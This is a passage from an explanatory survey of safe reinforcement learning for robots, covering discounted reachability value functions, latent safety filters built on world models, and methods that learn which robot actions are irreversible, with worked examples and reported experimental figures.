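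The discounted update is a *contraction*, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two candidate value functions by at most γ. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same value function from any starting point. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) describes a related discounted formula from earlier work that lets a grid computation start from any guess and gradually correct a wrong one.

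### How the discount delays an alarm

The price is that the discounted equation has a different solution from the exact one. Take four states in a row with margins 1, 1, 0.5 and −0.2. Each state leads to the next whatever the agent does, and the agent can never leave the last. The first three states are doomed, and the exact value of all four is −0.2. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values are, from the last state backwards:

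V₄ = −0.2

V₃ = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.13

V₂ = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.13) = −0.017

V₁ = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.017) ≈ 0.085

The first state in the chain is doomed, but its value is positive, so the monitor labels it safe and raises the alarm one step late. If there were a fork before the chain, the agent could still turn onto a safe road there. But a filter that checks the value of the next state would get 0.085 and let the agent into the chain. The alarm would sound one step after that, when the agent could no longer avoid failure.

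A discount closer to 1 moves the error further from the failure but slows learning. The table extends the chain backwards with more doomed states of margin 1. The last column gives the number of updates of the whole value function guaranteed to reduce any initial error to 1 percent of its original size.

| γ | Earliest alarm on the long chain | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 steps before failure | 44 |
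| 0.99 | 18 steps before failure | 459 |
| 0.999 | 182 steps before failure | 4,603 |

Raising the alarm threshold helps only a little. With γ = 0.9, a threshold of 0.1 would catch the first of the four states, but the value one step earlier is 0.18, which is above the threshold. It would also set off alarms in safe states where the agent only passes close to an obstacle.

The discounted equation averages the present margin with a number that is never larger than that margin, so the discounted value can't fall below the exact one. Discounting therefore causes missed alarms but no false ones. The false alarms that FISOR raised in Wang and Zhang's comparison must have come from some other part of its training.

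When the task is to reach a target without failing on the way, discounting makes the estimate conservative, because an episode that ends early counts as not having arrived. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that any discount factor γ yields a subset of the true reach-avoid set, and that this subset grows towards the true set as γ approaches 1.

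For plain avoidance, the usual remedy is to raise γ during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) proves that the discounted values approach the exact ones as γ goes to 1, even with an opponent, and then assumes that γ is close enough to 1. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) still uses the discounted form. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, in a method that learns the task and safety together. The method's update caps the agent's expected reward at the safety value, which marks the safe set exactly only as γ goes to 1.

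### Discounts that keep the sign

In this field, an *operator* is the rule that turns one estimate of the value function into the next. Several operators published in 2026 are designed to keep the contraction without moving the boundary. Unlike multiplying by a positive number, the standard discount can change a value's sign, because it adds a share of the present margin, which is positive until the agent fails.

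Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, replace the smallest margin with a sum. A state outside the failure set costs nothing, a state inside it has a negative score, and the value is the discounted total. However late the failure comes, its contribution stays negative. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the smallest margin and discount only the future:

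V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ max_a V(f(s, a)) }

The table applies both rules to the four-state chain with γ = 0.9. For the sum, each step in the last state scores −0.2.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Standard discount | 0.085 | −0.017 | −0.13 | −0.2 |
| Sum (Solanki and colleagues) | −1.46 | −1.62 | −1.8 | −2 |
| Discounted future (El-Hajj and colleagues) | −0.146 | −0.162 | −0.18 | −0.2 |

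Both papers prove that their update is a contraction and that the sign of its solution gives the right set for any discount. They give the proofs for a system that tries to reach a set, and state that the case of avoiding one follows by swapping the best control for the worst. Solanki and colleagues tested their rule on a system with two state variables, a point that moves along a line under a controlled acceleration. El-Hajj and colleagues added a car that moves at constant speed and has to avoid a round region. The boundary their neural network learned was close to the exact, undiscounted one.

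That training used the car's known equations. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether the updates always converge when a neural network replaces the exact value function, and they have not yet extended the method to handle disturbances.

By definition, keeping the sign also has a drawback. For the parked car, the equation of El-Hajj and colleagues becomes V = min{1, 0.9V}, whose only solution is 0. Over an infinite horizon, every state from which the agent can stay safe forever has the value 0 under both rules, so the value no longer shows how much room is left. The recovery policy therefore can't distinguish a wide detour from a near miss. Doomed states far from the failure also have values close to 0. On the long chain, the second rule gives about −0.001 fifty steps before the failure. The equation now puts the boundary in the right place, but a small error in the network can still put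 a state on the wrong side. The penalties in *Safe Value Functions* have the same weakness.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the sign in a related way. Its value is β^k if the agent reaches a known safe set after k steps without failing, and zero if it never does. Because β is between 0 and 1, β^k is positive for every k, so the discount doesn't change which states count as feasible.

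### Looking further ahead

The standard update looks one step ahead and relies on the network's estimate for everything after that. The update in *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks ahead a random number of steps n, on average 1/(1 − λ), and takes the worst margin the agent met on the way. It includes the network's estimate for the state after those n steps only with probability δⁿ. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction whenever δ is below 1 and that its solution approaches the exact value as λ goes to 1. So δ controls stability and λ controls accuracy, whereas γ controls both in the standard update.

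With λ and δ at 0.99, as in their main experiments, the first state of the four-state chain has a value of about −0.199, compared with −0.169 under the standard discount at γ = 0.99. On the long chain, the earliest alarm moves from 18 steps before the failure to about 70, so the delay is shorter but does not disappear.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid robot that walks on flat ground and is disturbed at the start of each run. In simulation, the learned value missed 0.2 percent of the states that led to a fall, against 49 percent for the standard discounted update. On a real robot that people pushed, the figures were 20 and 45 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the one-step update, which carries information backward from a fall only one step at a time. The bias in the four-state example also causes missed alarms, and the comparison doesn't separate the two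 causes, because at λ = 0 their update is identical to the standard one with γ = δ, and its results worsen to nearly the standard update's level.

The researchers' value describes one fixed walking policy rather than the best possible one, so they can check it by running that policy on the robot and recording what happens.

A third way is to do without the discount. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) learns the value over a limited time span, working backwards from the end. Because the values at the end are correct, exact values can spread back from there. The result holds only for that time span.

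### The car and the round obstacle

The car in the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues moves at a constant 1 m/s and can't brake. Every 0.05 s, it can go straight or turn left or right at 1.25 radians per second. Its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading, and it fails if it enters a circle of radius 0.5 m.

The points of no return can be calculated from the geometry. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 1/1.25 = 0.8 m. A car driving straight at the centre of the circle can still turn away if it is at least 0.52 m from the edge. From just inside that distance, turning as tightly as possible only delays the collision, which comes after about 0.7 s, or 15 steps.

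Nakamura and colleagues computed the exact value function on a grid and compared two learned monitors with it. They gave the first the car's position, heading and equations of motion, as well as the exact margin function. They gave the second the heading and a 128-by-128-pixel image. For the second, they used 2,000 recorded drives with random steering to train a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next given its actions. The world model condenses each observation into 544 numbers. A small classifier learned from labelled images which of these condensed states were collisions, and its output served as the margin function.

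The safety values then came from drives simulated entirely inside the world model. Each drive began from a recorded observation and lasted only 25 steps, because longer ones might drift into situations unlike any in the records. Both monitors used the standard discounted equation and the same learning algorithm, so Nakamura and colleagues attribute any loss of accuracy in the second to the world model.

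The monitors had almost the same F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines false positives and false negatives, but they made different mistakes.

| | From the true state | From images |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Missed alarms, share of all states | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, share of all states | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Missed alarms, share of unsafe states | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| False alarms, share of safe states | 1.0% | 2.7% |

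The image monitor raised more than twice as many false alarms as the other monitor and missed about a quarter as many unsafe states. If a collision is much worse than an unnecessary turn, the image monitor is better, although its F1 score is slightly lower. The published F1 scores also measure detection of safe states, which make up 78 percent of the total. Computing F1 for unsafe states from the same counts gives 0.957 and 0.948.

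Even these figures overstate how well the monitors detect points of no return, because the unsafe states include those in which the car is already inside the circle. For any given heading, the positions outside the circle from which the car can no longer avoid entering it cover about 0.32 m², while the circle covers 0.79 m². Roughly seven in ten unsafe states are therefore collisions, which a monitor can recognise without predicting anything. If all the missed states were outside the circle, the true-state monitor missed about 17 percent of the points of no return and the image monitor about 5 percent.

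Nakamura and colleagues separately tested the learned recovery policies from 250 starting states where the exact controller can keep the car safe. The policy given the true state succeeded from 246 of them, and the policy given images succeeded from 240. A filter that uses one of these learned policies therefore has to step in before the car reaches a state where that policy fails, even if the exact controller could still recover.

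### A world model without right turns

In another version of the experiment, the recorded drives contained only straight driving and left turns. The monitor trained on the resulting world model classified states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape. Suppose the car is 0.8 m short of the circle's centre, measured along its direction of travel, and 0.4 m to the right of it. Going straight or turning left leads into the circle. A hard right turn avoids it, but the monitor classifies the state as unsafe because the recorded drives contained no right turns.

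The error goes in this direction because the equation uses the value of the best action. Removing an action can lower that value but never raise it, and a lower value means more false alarms. Wang and Zhang's method can make the same error when its records contain no attempted escapes. The opposite error occurs if a world model wrongly predicts that some manoeuvre works. The maximum over actions then selects that manoeuvre, the value comes out too high, and the monitor gives no alarm in a doomed state. The test without right turns doesn't cover this second error, which is more dangerous for a filter.

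A cautious monitor can also limit the data available to improve it. If its filter keeps the car out of every state that seems to need a right turn, new drives under the filter will contain few successful right turns.

### What three dimensions leave out

The experiment needed a system small enough for a grid, which also makes other parts of the test easier. Random steering in an area about two metres wide covers nearly every combination of position, heading and action, whereas random movements of a robot arm cover a tiny fraction of what the arm could do. The image and heading also contain the car's whole state, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor works when it can't observe something that determines the outcome.

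The short time to failure also helps. A head-on collision becomes unavoidable at most about 15 steps ahead, so a 25-step simulated drive can include both the point of no return and the collision. If the point of no return came hundreds of steps before the failure, a 25-step drive could not include both, and the discount could obscure the boundary far more. The simulator also labelled every collision correctly, and no wind or other driver affected the car.

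According to Solanki and colleagues, exact grid solutions become impractical beyond roughly six dimensions. The paper by Nakamura and colleagues also covers robot arms, where no grid solution exists and the researchers can only count failures.

*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a check that doesn't need the exact solution. It measures how far a learned value function is from satisfying the equation it should satisfy, and turns this into a bound on the error. If the error is at most ε everywhere, the sign is certain wherever the learned value is further than ε from zero, and only the other states remain undecided. An automated proof program has to confirm the bound for every state in a region, since a sample could miss the worst one. So far the demonstration covers only the point moving along a line, which has one state variable fewer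 than the car.

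## Predicting spills and toppled blocks with a camera-equipped robot arm

When a robot arm jerks an open bag of sweets upwards by its closed end, a spill can become inevitable before any sweets have left the bag. Nobody has good equations for how the sweets, the soft bag and the gripper move together, and the cameras can't see where the sweets are inside the bag. Nakamura and colleagues therefore applied the method they had checked on the simulated car to two robot-arm tasks, one in simulation and one on a real arm. They call the result a *latent safety filter*, because it works on *latent states*, the condensed descriptions of a scene that a world model computes from camera images.

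### Building the filter

Building the filter starts with recordings of the robot. For the bag task, Nakamura and colleagues made 1,300 recordings with one fixed camera and one on the arm's wrist, at 15 images per second. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling anything, and in 150 it caused a spill. An existing image network turned each image into about 98,000 numbers, and the world model learned to predict the next set of numbers from the last three sets and the arm's actions. The recordings must include spills because the model can't learn to predict an outcome that never occurs in its data.

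The lead author then marked the first frame in each recording where the failure was visible. This took about two and a half hours in total, or seven seconds per recording. It did not require judging whether the bag could still have been saved in an earlier frame.

From these labels, a small network, the failure classifier, learns a score ℓ(z) for each latent state z. Training reduces the sum of two averages:

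average over safe images of max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} + average over failure images of max{0, δ + ℓ(z)}

The sum is zero when every safe image scores at least δ and every failure image scores −δ or less. Because δ is positive, the network can't bring the sum to zero by scoring every image zero. The score then serves as the margin function, but unlike the distance to a wall, it doesn't measure how near a failure is, because the labels only mark each image as safe or a failure. Nakamura and colleagues also compress the scores to between −1 and 1, so that all clearly safe states score about the same.

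The system learns the safety value by practicing inside the world model, using the discounted safety Bellman equation. The simulated car had only three actions to compare, but an arm has a continuous range, so a second network, the recovery policy, learns to propose the action with the highest value. The discount factor is 0.9999. In the previous section's long chain, this discount would delay an alarm only if the point of no return came more than about 1,800 steps before the failure.

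While the arm is working, the filter feeds each action the task policy proposes into the world model and evaluates the predicted next state. The recovery policy takes over unless that state's value is above a threshold, which was 0.4 for the simulated task and 0.3 for the bag.

### Fourteen steps before the failure

In the simulated task, the arm must pick up a green block that stands between two red ones, with little space on either side. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but it fails if either falls over. A filter that only prevented collisions would be useless, because the arm can hardly reach the green block without touching the others.

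Nakamura and colleagues examined one sequence of 28 steps that they knew would end in failure. In it, the arm hits the red blocks hard enough to topple them. The value function turns negative at step 14, when the blocks begin to tip, but the classifier detects a failure only at step 28, when they have fallen.

Those 14 steps are lead time before the failure, not before the boundary. If the value is right, the arm crossed the boundary with its action at step 13, so an alarm at step 14 comes just too late. To prevent the failure, the filter would have had to reject an action before the alarm, which it can do only if the world model predicts the tipping before it starts. The filter is designed to evaluate the predicted next state and step in while the value is still positive. But the arm carried out this sequence without the filter, so the sequence doesn't show how much earlier the filter would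 have acted.

The value could also be wrong by a few steps in either direction. Perhaps the arm could still have steadied a tipping block at step 14, or the block was already moving too fast to stop at step 12. Restarting the simulator from each of these steps and trying many recovery movements would help locate the boundary, but Nakamura and colleagues don't report doing this.

To test whether the filter prevents failures, they ran the task from 50 starting positions of the blocks. They compared it with SQRL, a filter that estimates the discounted probability of a future failure and steps in when that estimate exceeds a limit. Both filters used the same world model and failure classifier.

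| | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The task policy had learned with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still toppled one in 18 of the 50 runs. The latent safety filter reduced this to 10 and left no run unfinished. With the stricter limit, SQRL had 11 failures but left 35 runs unfinished. A difference of one failure in 50 runs means little, so the latent filter's advantage is that the arm completes its task more often. Nakamura and colleagues also describe their filter as less sensitive to its settings, but the table isn't enough to confirm this because they report two limits for SQRL and only one threshold for their own filter.

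### Lifting an open bag of sweets

On the real arm, a run counted as a failure if even one Skittle fell out of the bag. Nakamura and colleagues needed a task policy that would fail often, so they trained one on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. They had sealed the opening from the inside, so nothing fell out and the training data contained no evidence that this grip was dangerous. They trained a second policy on 100 careful demonstrations in which a person gripped the bag in the middle. Each policy then made 15 successful grasps with the filter and 15 without it.

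According to the paper, the filter reduced the dangerous policy's failures by 63.6 percent, from 73.4 percent of runs to 26.4 percent. The 26.4 is slightly off, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of failures in 15 runs. The paper also mentions four failures with the filter, which is 26.7 percent. The rate without the filter corresponds to 11 failures, and a fall from 11 to 4 is a 63.6 percent reduction, so that figure is right. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 3 percent of the time.

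The filter also made the spills smaller. Without it, the dangerous policy often spilled about 85 percent of the bag's contents. With it, three of the four failures spilled a single Skittle, and the fourth spilled 24 percent. The labels didn't distinguish small spills from large ones, so the filter had not learned to favor small ones. The careful policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

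The same filter worked when a person controlled the arm. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the bag's closed end and slowed side-to-side movements, but did not interfere when the person lifted it by its open end.

### What a safety margin costs

Both thresholds are above zero to allow for errors and delays, so the filter also rejects some actions that would have been safe. The classifier's scores are not distances, so a threshold of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any known number of centimetres or seconds.

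*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this conservatism on a simulated ball that has to roll through a maze with a block in its way. The filter brakes the ball whenever it rejects an action, and an action counts as unsafe if the ball then touches a wall or the block despite braking. An action can therefore count as unsafe even if a better policy than braking would have avoided the collision.

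They chose the threshold by *conformal calibration*, a statistical method that uses examples the filter has not learned from. For a 2 percent limit, they scored 598 unsafe actions and set the threshold so that only ten would pass. A new unsafe action from the same source then has at most a 2 percent chance of passing. The table gives the share of safe actions that the filter refused at different limits. In the middle column, the filter used the latent states of the world model that also plans the ball's route. In the last column, it used a separate image network that had learned only from the safety labels.

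| Unsafe actions let through, at most | Safe actions refused, world model's latent states | Safe actions refused, separate network |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

The world model's latent states do worse because they leave out the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the world model's latent states classified the action the same way in both scenes of every pair. The filter with the separate network classified it correctly in both scenes in 86 percent of pairs.

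A filter that can't detect the block can still meet the overall limit by being strict about walls. At the 2 percent setting, the filter on the world model's latent states let through 1.8 percent of all unsafe actions, but 15 percent of those in which the block was the danger. It also stopped the ball so often that the ball reached only 39 percent of the reachable goals, compared with 72 percent without a filter. With the separate network, the ball still reached 72 percent, but it touched a wall in 6 percent of runs instead of 1 percent.

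### When the model predicts a safe future that won't happen

The main objection to latent safety filters is that the world model may predict an escape that doesn't work, in which case the filter won't intervene. The car test without right turns didn't cover this error.

Nakamura and colleagues may have found an example when they tested the filter on bags it had never encountered, replaying a movement known to cause a spill. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black tablecloth, but not from bags of plain and peanut M&Ms. The researchers suspect that the image network recognised the new bags as similar, while the world model still predicted the motion of a Skittles bag, which is less stiff. With the plain M&Ms, the filter stepped in before the first sweet fell out, but too late for the arm's recovery policy to prevent the spill.

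Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give a clearer example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained a world model on recordings in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden area. When they used the model to predict a drive into that area, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place.

Their remedy, called UNISafe, treats unfamiliar territory as a failure, much as Dyna-SAuR does. For the robot arm, five extra networks each predict the next latent state as a range of likely values. The uncertainty u is the spread of their pooled prediction minus the average spread of the individual ones. If all five predict the same wide range, the outcome is random but familiar, and u is zero. If each predicts a narrow range in a different place, the networks lack data, and u is large. The new margin function is

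min{ ℓ(z), κ(u_max − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier reports a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds u_max, a limit that Seo and colleagues set by conformal calibration on recordings they had kept out of training. The value function then marks states from which the robot can't avoid either a known failure or a situation the model doesn't know.

In their simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Each method started from 1,000 random positions. The last row shows a version that doesn't separate missing knowledge from randomness.

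| | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented about twice as many failures as the original filter, but it overrode the task policy five times as often. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures still but left many more tasks unfinished. In a Jenga test with a real arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 movements that had brought down the tower. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the original filter.

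The remedy works only if the networks' predictions differ when they are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a slippery area in the simulated car's path, where the car moved one and a half times as fast as in the training data. The networks had all been trained on the same recordings and their predictions still agreed, so the estimated uncertainty stayed below the limit until the car crashed.

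Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the latent state computed from the next camera image. They collect the recent errors and derive a radius r from them, and the filter then uses the lowest value within that radius of the predicted state ẑ:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ r

When the predictions are accurate, r is small and the filter behaves almost like the original. When they start to fail, r grows, up to a fixed maximum, and the filter intervenes sooner. Each run starts with r at the maximum because there are no prediction errors to base it on yet.

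In one simulated task, a robot arm carries a globe past a vase to a shelf. In Cao and Bansal's example, the original filter stepped in only after the vase had tilted past the point of no return. Their filter intervened earlier, and the arm placed the globe without knocking over the vase. When they disturbed the world model further, for instance by feeding it old camera images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classed ordinary states as unfamiliar and stalled the arm.

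They also made 480 runs on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded throws, half of which had failed. With delayed camera images, their filter rescued twice as many of the failed throws as the best of the other filters. But their filter becomes more cautious only after a prediction has gone wrong, which is too late if the first wrong prediction comes at the push after which the vase can't be saved.

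### New constraints and new robots

The original filter covers only the failures that somebody labelled before training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a constraint while the robot is in use, by supplying a picture of the unwanted outcome. The margin function then measures how much the current scene differs from the picture. Comparing raw latent states worked poorly, so a further network learns which differences matter, such as where the objects lie on a table. During training, any image from the recordings can serve as the forbidden outcome.

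On the simulated car, AnySafe classified 8 percent of unsafe states as safe, twice the rate of a latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle, but AnySafe's recovery policy kept the car safe slightly more often. Agrawal and colleagues then tested AnySafe on a real arm that swept sweets across a table. They compared it with three fixed filters, each trained for a different part of the table. When the picture showed sweets lying between two of those parts, only AnySafe detected the danger. The method works only with pictures like those in the world model's training data, and the extra network needs detailed labels of where objects are.

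Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, state the constraint in words, such as "avoid the milk box". Their filter takes its latent states from a large model that already links images, language and robot movements, and it learned its safety values in a simulator, not in a world model. In a task where the arm moves a block past several objects, the filter reduced collisions from 76 to 46 percent of runs, but successful runs fell from 100 to 40 percent. The filter did respond to the wording. When the researchers steered the arm towards an object, the arm hit it in 26 percent of runs if the constraint named that object and in 74 percent if it didn't. With objects that were new to the filter, collisions with the named object rose to 52 percent.

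Tabbara and colleagues tried to automate the labelling of failures, as Nakamura and colleagues had suggested. They showed images to eleven models that process both pictures and text and asked whether the robot had violated the constraint. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4 percent of the failures, so the researchers kept using exact distances from the simulator. More capable models have appeared since.

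In *CrossSafe*, the same three researchers built a single filter for several robots (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026). Two arms can make the same hand movement while their elbows follow different paths, so an action that is safe for one robot may make another hit an obstacle. The filter therefore takes in the position, speed and place in the chain of every arm segment. The researchers trained it in simulation on four two-armed robots at a time and tested it on those four and a fifth. The filter reduced the share of runs in which a robot hit an obstacle from 64.1 percent to 39.8 percent on the robots used in training and 49.8 percent on the fifth. The share of successful runs also fell, from 32.2 percent to 23.7 and 29.4 percent respectively. When the filter had not been trained on one of the robots, the Piper, that robot's collision rate rose from 51.6 to 56 percent.

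The discount factor may be one reason why so many collisions remain. CrossSafe uses 0.9, and its robots act 25 times a second. In the previous section's long chain, that discount delayed the alarm until two steps before the failure, which here would leave 0.08 s to move an arm out of the way. The alarm should come earlier for CrossSafe, because its margin is a distance that shrinks as the arm approaches the obstacle.

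## Learning whether a robot can get back to safety

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) starts from the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off its table. This may damage nothing, but training stops until a person puts the object back. A simulator can restore the scene automatically after every attempt. With a real robot, a person has to do it, so it helps if the robot can recognise which actions it won't be able to undo.

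Being able to undo an action is a stricter condition than being able to avoid failure. If a robot can return to its starting state without failing, and can stay safe there, it can avoid failure forever, so it is inside the viability kernel. The car stuck in a blind alley is also inside the viability kernel, even though it can't return to where it started. An alarm for irreversible actions therefore also goes off in some safe states.

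### Training the robot to undo its own actions

One way to find out whether a robot can return is to train it to return. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to bring the robot back to a starting state, earning more reward the closer it gets. From this reward the method learns Q_reset(s, a), the discounted total that the reset policy would collect if the robot first took action a in state s. Each action of the forward policy has to pass a check:

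Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If it fails the check, the robot doesn't carry it out, and the reset policy takes over at once.

With a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the value would be the probability that a reset succeeds. In the main experiments, the reset policy can collect up to 1 point at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, so values range from 0 to 100 and also depend on how quickly the robot returns. A high threshold therefore makes the robot avoid actions that would make the return slow, as well as those that would make it impossible. For example, if the policy earned nothing on the way back and 1 point per step afterwards, a threshold of 80 would reject every action from which the return takes more than 22 steps, while a threshold of 10 would allow up to 229.

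The estimate describes what the reset policy can currently do, so the region open to the robot grows as that policy learns. Eysenbach and colleagues used this to teach a simulated arm to put a peg into a hole. The peg starts in the hole, the forward policy pulls it out, and the reset policy puts it back. The check stops the forward policy close to the hole at first and further away later, so insertion gets harder as the arm gets better at it. An arm that practised only insertion, always starting with the peg outside the hole, never learned the task.

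All the experiments ran in simulation. In one, an arm pushes a puck to a goal and can knock it out of reach. In another, a two-legged runner can jump off a cliff. On the puck task, the method reached the same reward as restoring the scene after every attempt, with half as many manual resets. On the cliff task, it earned more reward than that baseline with about a tenth as many resets. Raising the threshold to 80 on the puck task cut manual resets by a further third with almost no loss of reward.

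The robot also has to decide when to call a person. A different policy might have succeeded where a reset failed, so the method calls for help only after N failed attempts in a row. On the puck task, calling after one failed attempt cut manual resets by 64 percent compared with the usual procedure. Allowing four attempts cut them by another factor of 2.5, but the robot learned nothing while it was stuck, and its reward fell by somewhat less than a quarter.

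A value network can output almost any value for a state the robot has never visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train 20 of them, and by default the robot aborts if any network's value falls below the threshold. With a single network, the arm failed to learn the puck task and still needed many manual resets. Even with 20, the robot can't avoid a dangerous state until it has been stuck in that state or a similar one, a limit that the work on exploration requirements made precise.

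### What the order of events reveals

Recordings contain evidence of irreversibility even if nobody tries to undo anything. When a glass falls off a table and breaks, the whole glass always appears before the shards, whereas a bouncing rubber ball is in the air both before and after it is on the floor. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference by training a network to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. When the network is nearly certain, the method treats the change from the earlier observation to the later one as irreversible. It needs no rewards, labels or reset policy.

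Let ψ(s′, s) be the probability that s comes after s′ in a run that contains both. If action a leads from s to s′, its *empirical reversibility* is the average of ψ(s′, s) over the possible next states. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

empirical reversibility ≥ ½ × probability that the agent's policy returns to s

An empirical reversibility of 0.01 therefore means the policy undoes the action at most 2 percent of the time. The factor of one half is there because an agent that moves back and forth forever produces both orders equally often. The bouncing ball scores about 0.5, and the broken glass scores 0.

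The theorem is about the policy that made the recordings, so the order of events can mislead. If a robot ends every run by dropping the ball into a box, the ball in the box looks as irreversible as the broken glass, although the robot could take it out again. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore assume that the policy changes during learning and stays somewhat random. If the policy gives every action a probability of at least ρ in every state, an action that the agent can undo in K steps has an empirical reversibility of at least ρ^K/2.

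This guarantee shrinks very quickly as K grows. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a warehouse worker pushes boxes onto marked squares, the paper shows a push against a wall that takes at least 17 moves to undo. If the worker chooses among four directions at random, the bound is 0.25¹⁷/2, or about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too close to zero for any practical threshold to separate the two. The network can still get such cases right by generalising from others. In the Sokoban tests, its estimates matched the true reversibility with high accuracy.

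Irreversible events can also look reversible. If someone sweeps up the shards of a broken glass and sets out a new one while the camera is running, the recording shows a whole glass both before and after the shards. A person who picks up objects a robot has dropped has the same effect on the robot's records, so both observations in a pair have to come from the same period between resets.

Some irreversible actions are necessary. The Sokoban worker has to push a box against a wall if its target square is there. One version of the method therefore allows actions that are hard to undo but subtracts a penalty for them, and a large enough reward can outweigh that penalty. With this penalty, a standard learning agent consistently solved all 1,000 levels in the test set. A second version rejects such actions and draws new ones until one passes. In a small garden world, an agent with this filter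 learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass during training, though it learned more slowly.

The filter can work even when its training data are poor. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained it on recordings of a pole-balancing cart that moved at random and dropped the pole after 20 steps on average. They then let the cart move at random again while the filter rejected the moves that were hardest to undo. They called the resulting scores "seemingly infinite", in runs of up to 50,000 steps. Two agents trained in the usual way managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

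### Asking a person where the robot got stuck

A person can often see whether a robot is stuck, but labelling every state would take far too long. PAINT, a method by Xie and colleagues, needs only a few labels because a robot that can't get back stays stuck until someone helps it. All the reversible states between two resets therefore come before the irreversible ones, and the labels only have to locate the change. Suppose the robot has worked for 25,000 steps since its last reset. The person first judges step 12,500. If the robot could still have gone back from there, all the earlier steps are reversible too, and the person judges step 18,750 next. Each answer halves the remaining range, so 15 answers are enough to label all 25,000 steps.

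The person answers these questions while resetting the robot, so the labels require no extra visits. In a simulated task where an arm puts a mug in its place, PAINT used 1,021 labels and 80 resets. In a peg insertion task, it used 2,083 labels and 124 resets. That is about 13 and 17 labels per reset, close to what the halving rule predicts.

The labels have two uses. In training, any action that leads to an irreversible state receives the value

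(R_min − ε)/(1 − γ)

which is what the agent would earn if it received slightly less than the worst possible reward for ever. The penalty comes where the robot gets stuck, however long it then goes on moving. The labels also train a classifier, and the robot calls for a reset when the classifier's estimate that the state is reversible falls below 0.5. While it waits, it can make random movements to collect more examples of irreversible states, which improved learning in a maze task. That is reasonable for a mug on the floor but not for a damaged robot.

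PAINT requests help after the robot has entered an irreversible state, and sometimes the state is labeled irreversible only after the actual point of no return. For example, the simulated runner counts as stuck once it is lying on its back. While it is tipping over, its state counts as reversible, even if nothing can stop the fall.

On the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed far fewer resets than Leave No Trace or the temporal-order method with a similar rule for calling a person. Over three million steps, it needed up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods. With the runner, PAINT needed about 750 resets, as many as a version that received a correct label at every step.

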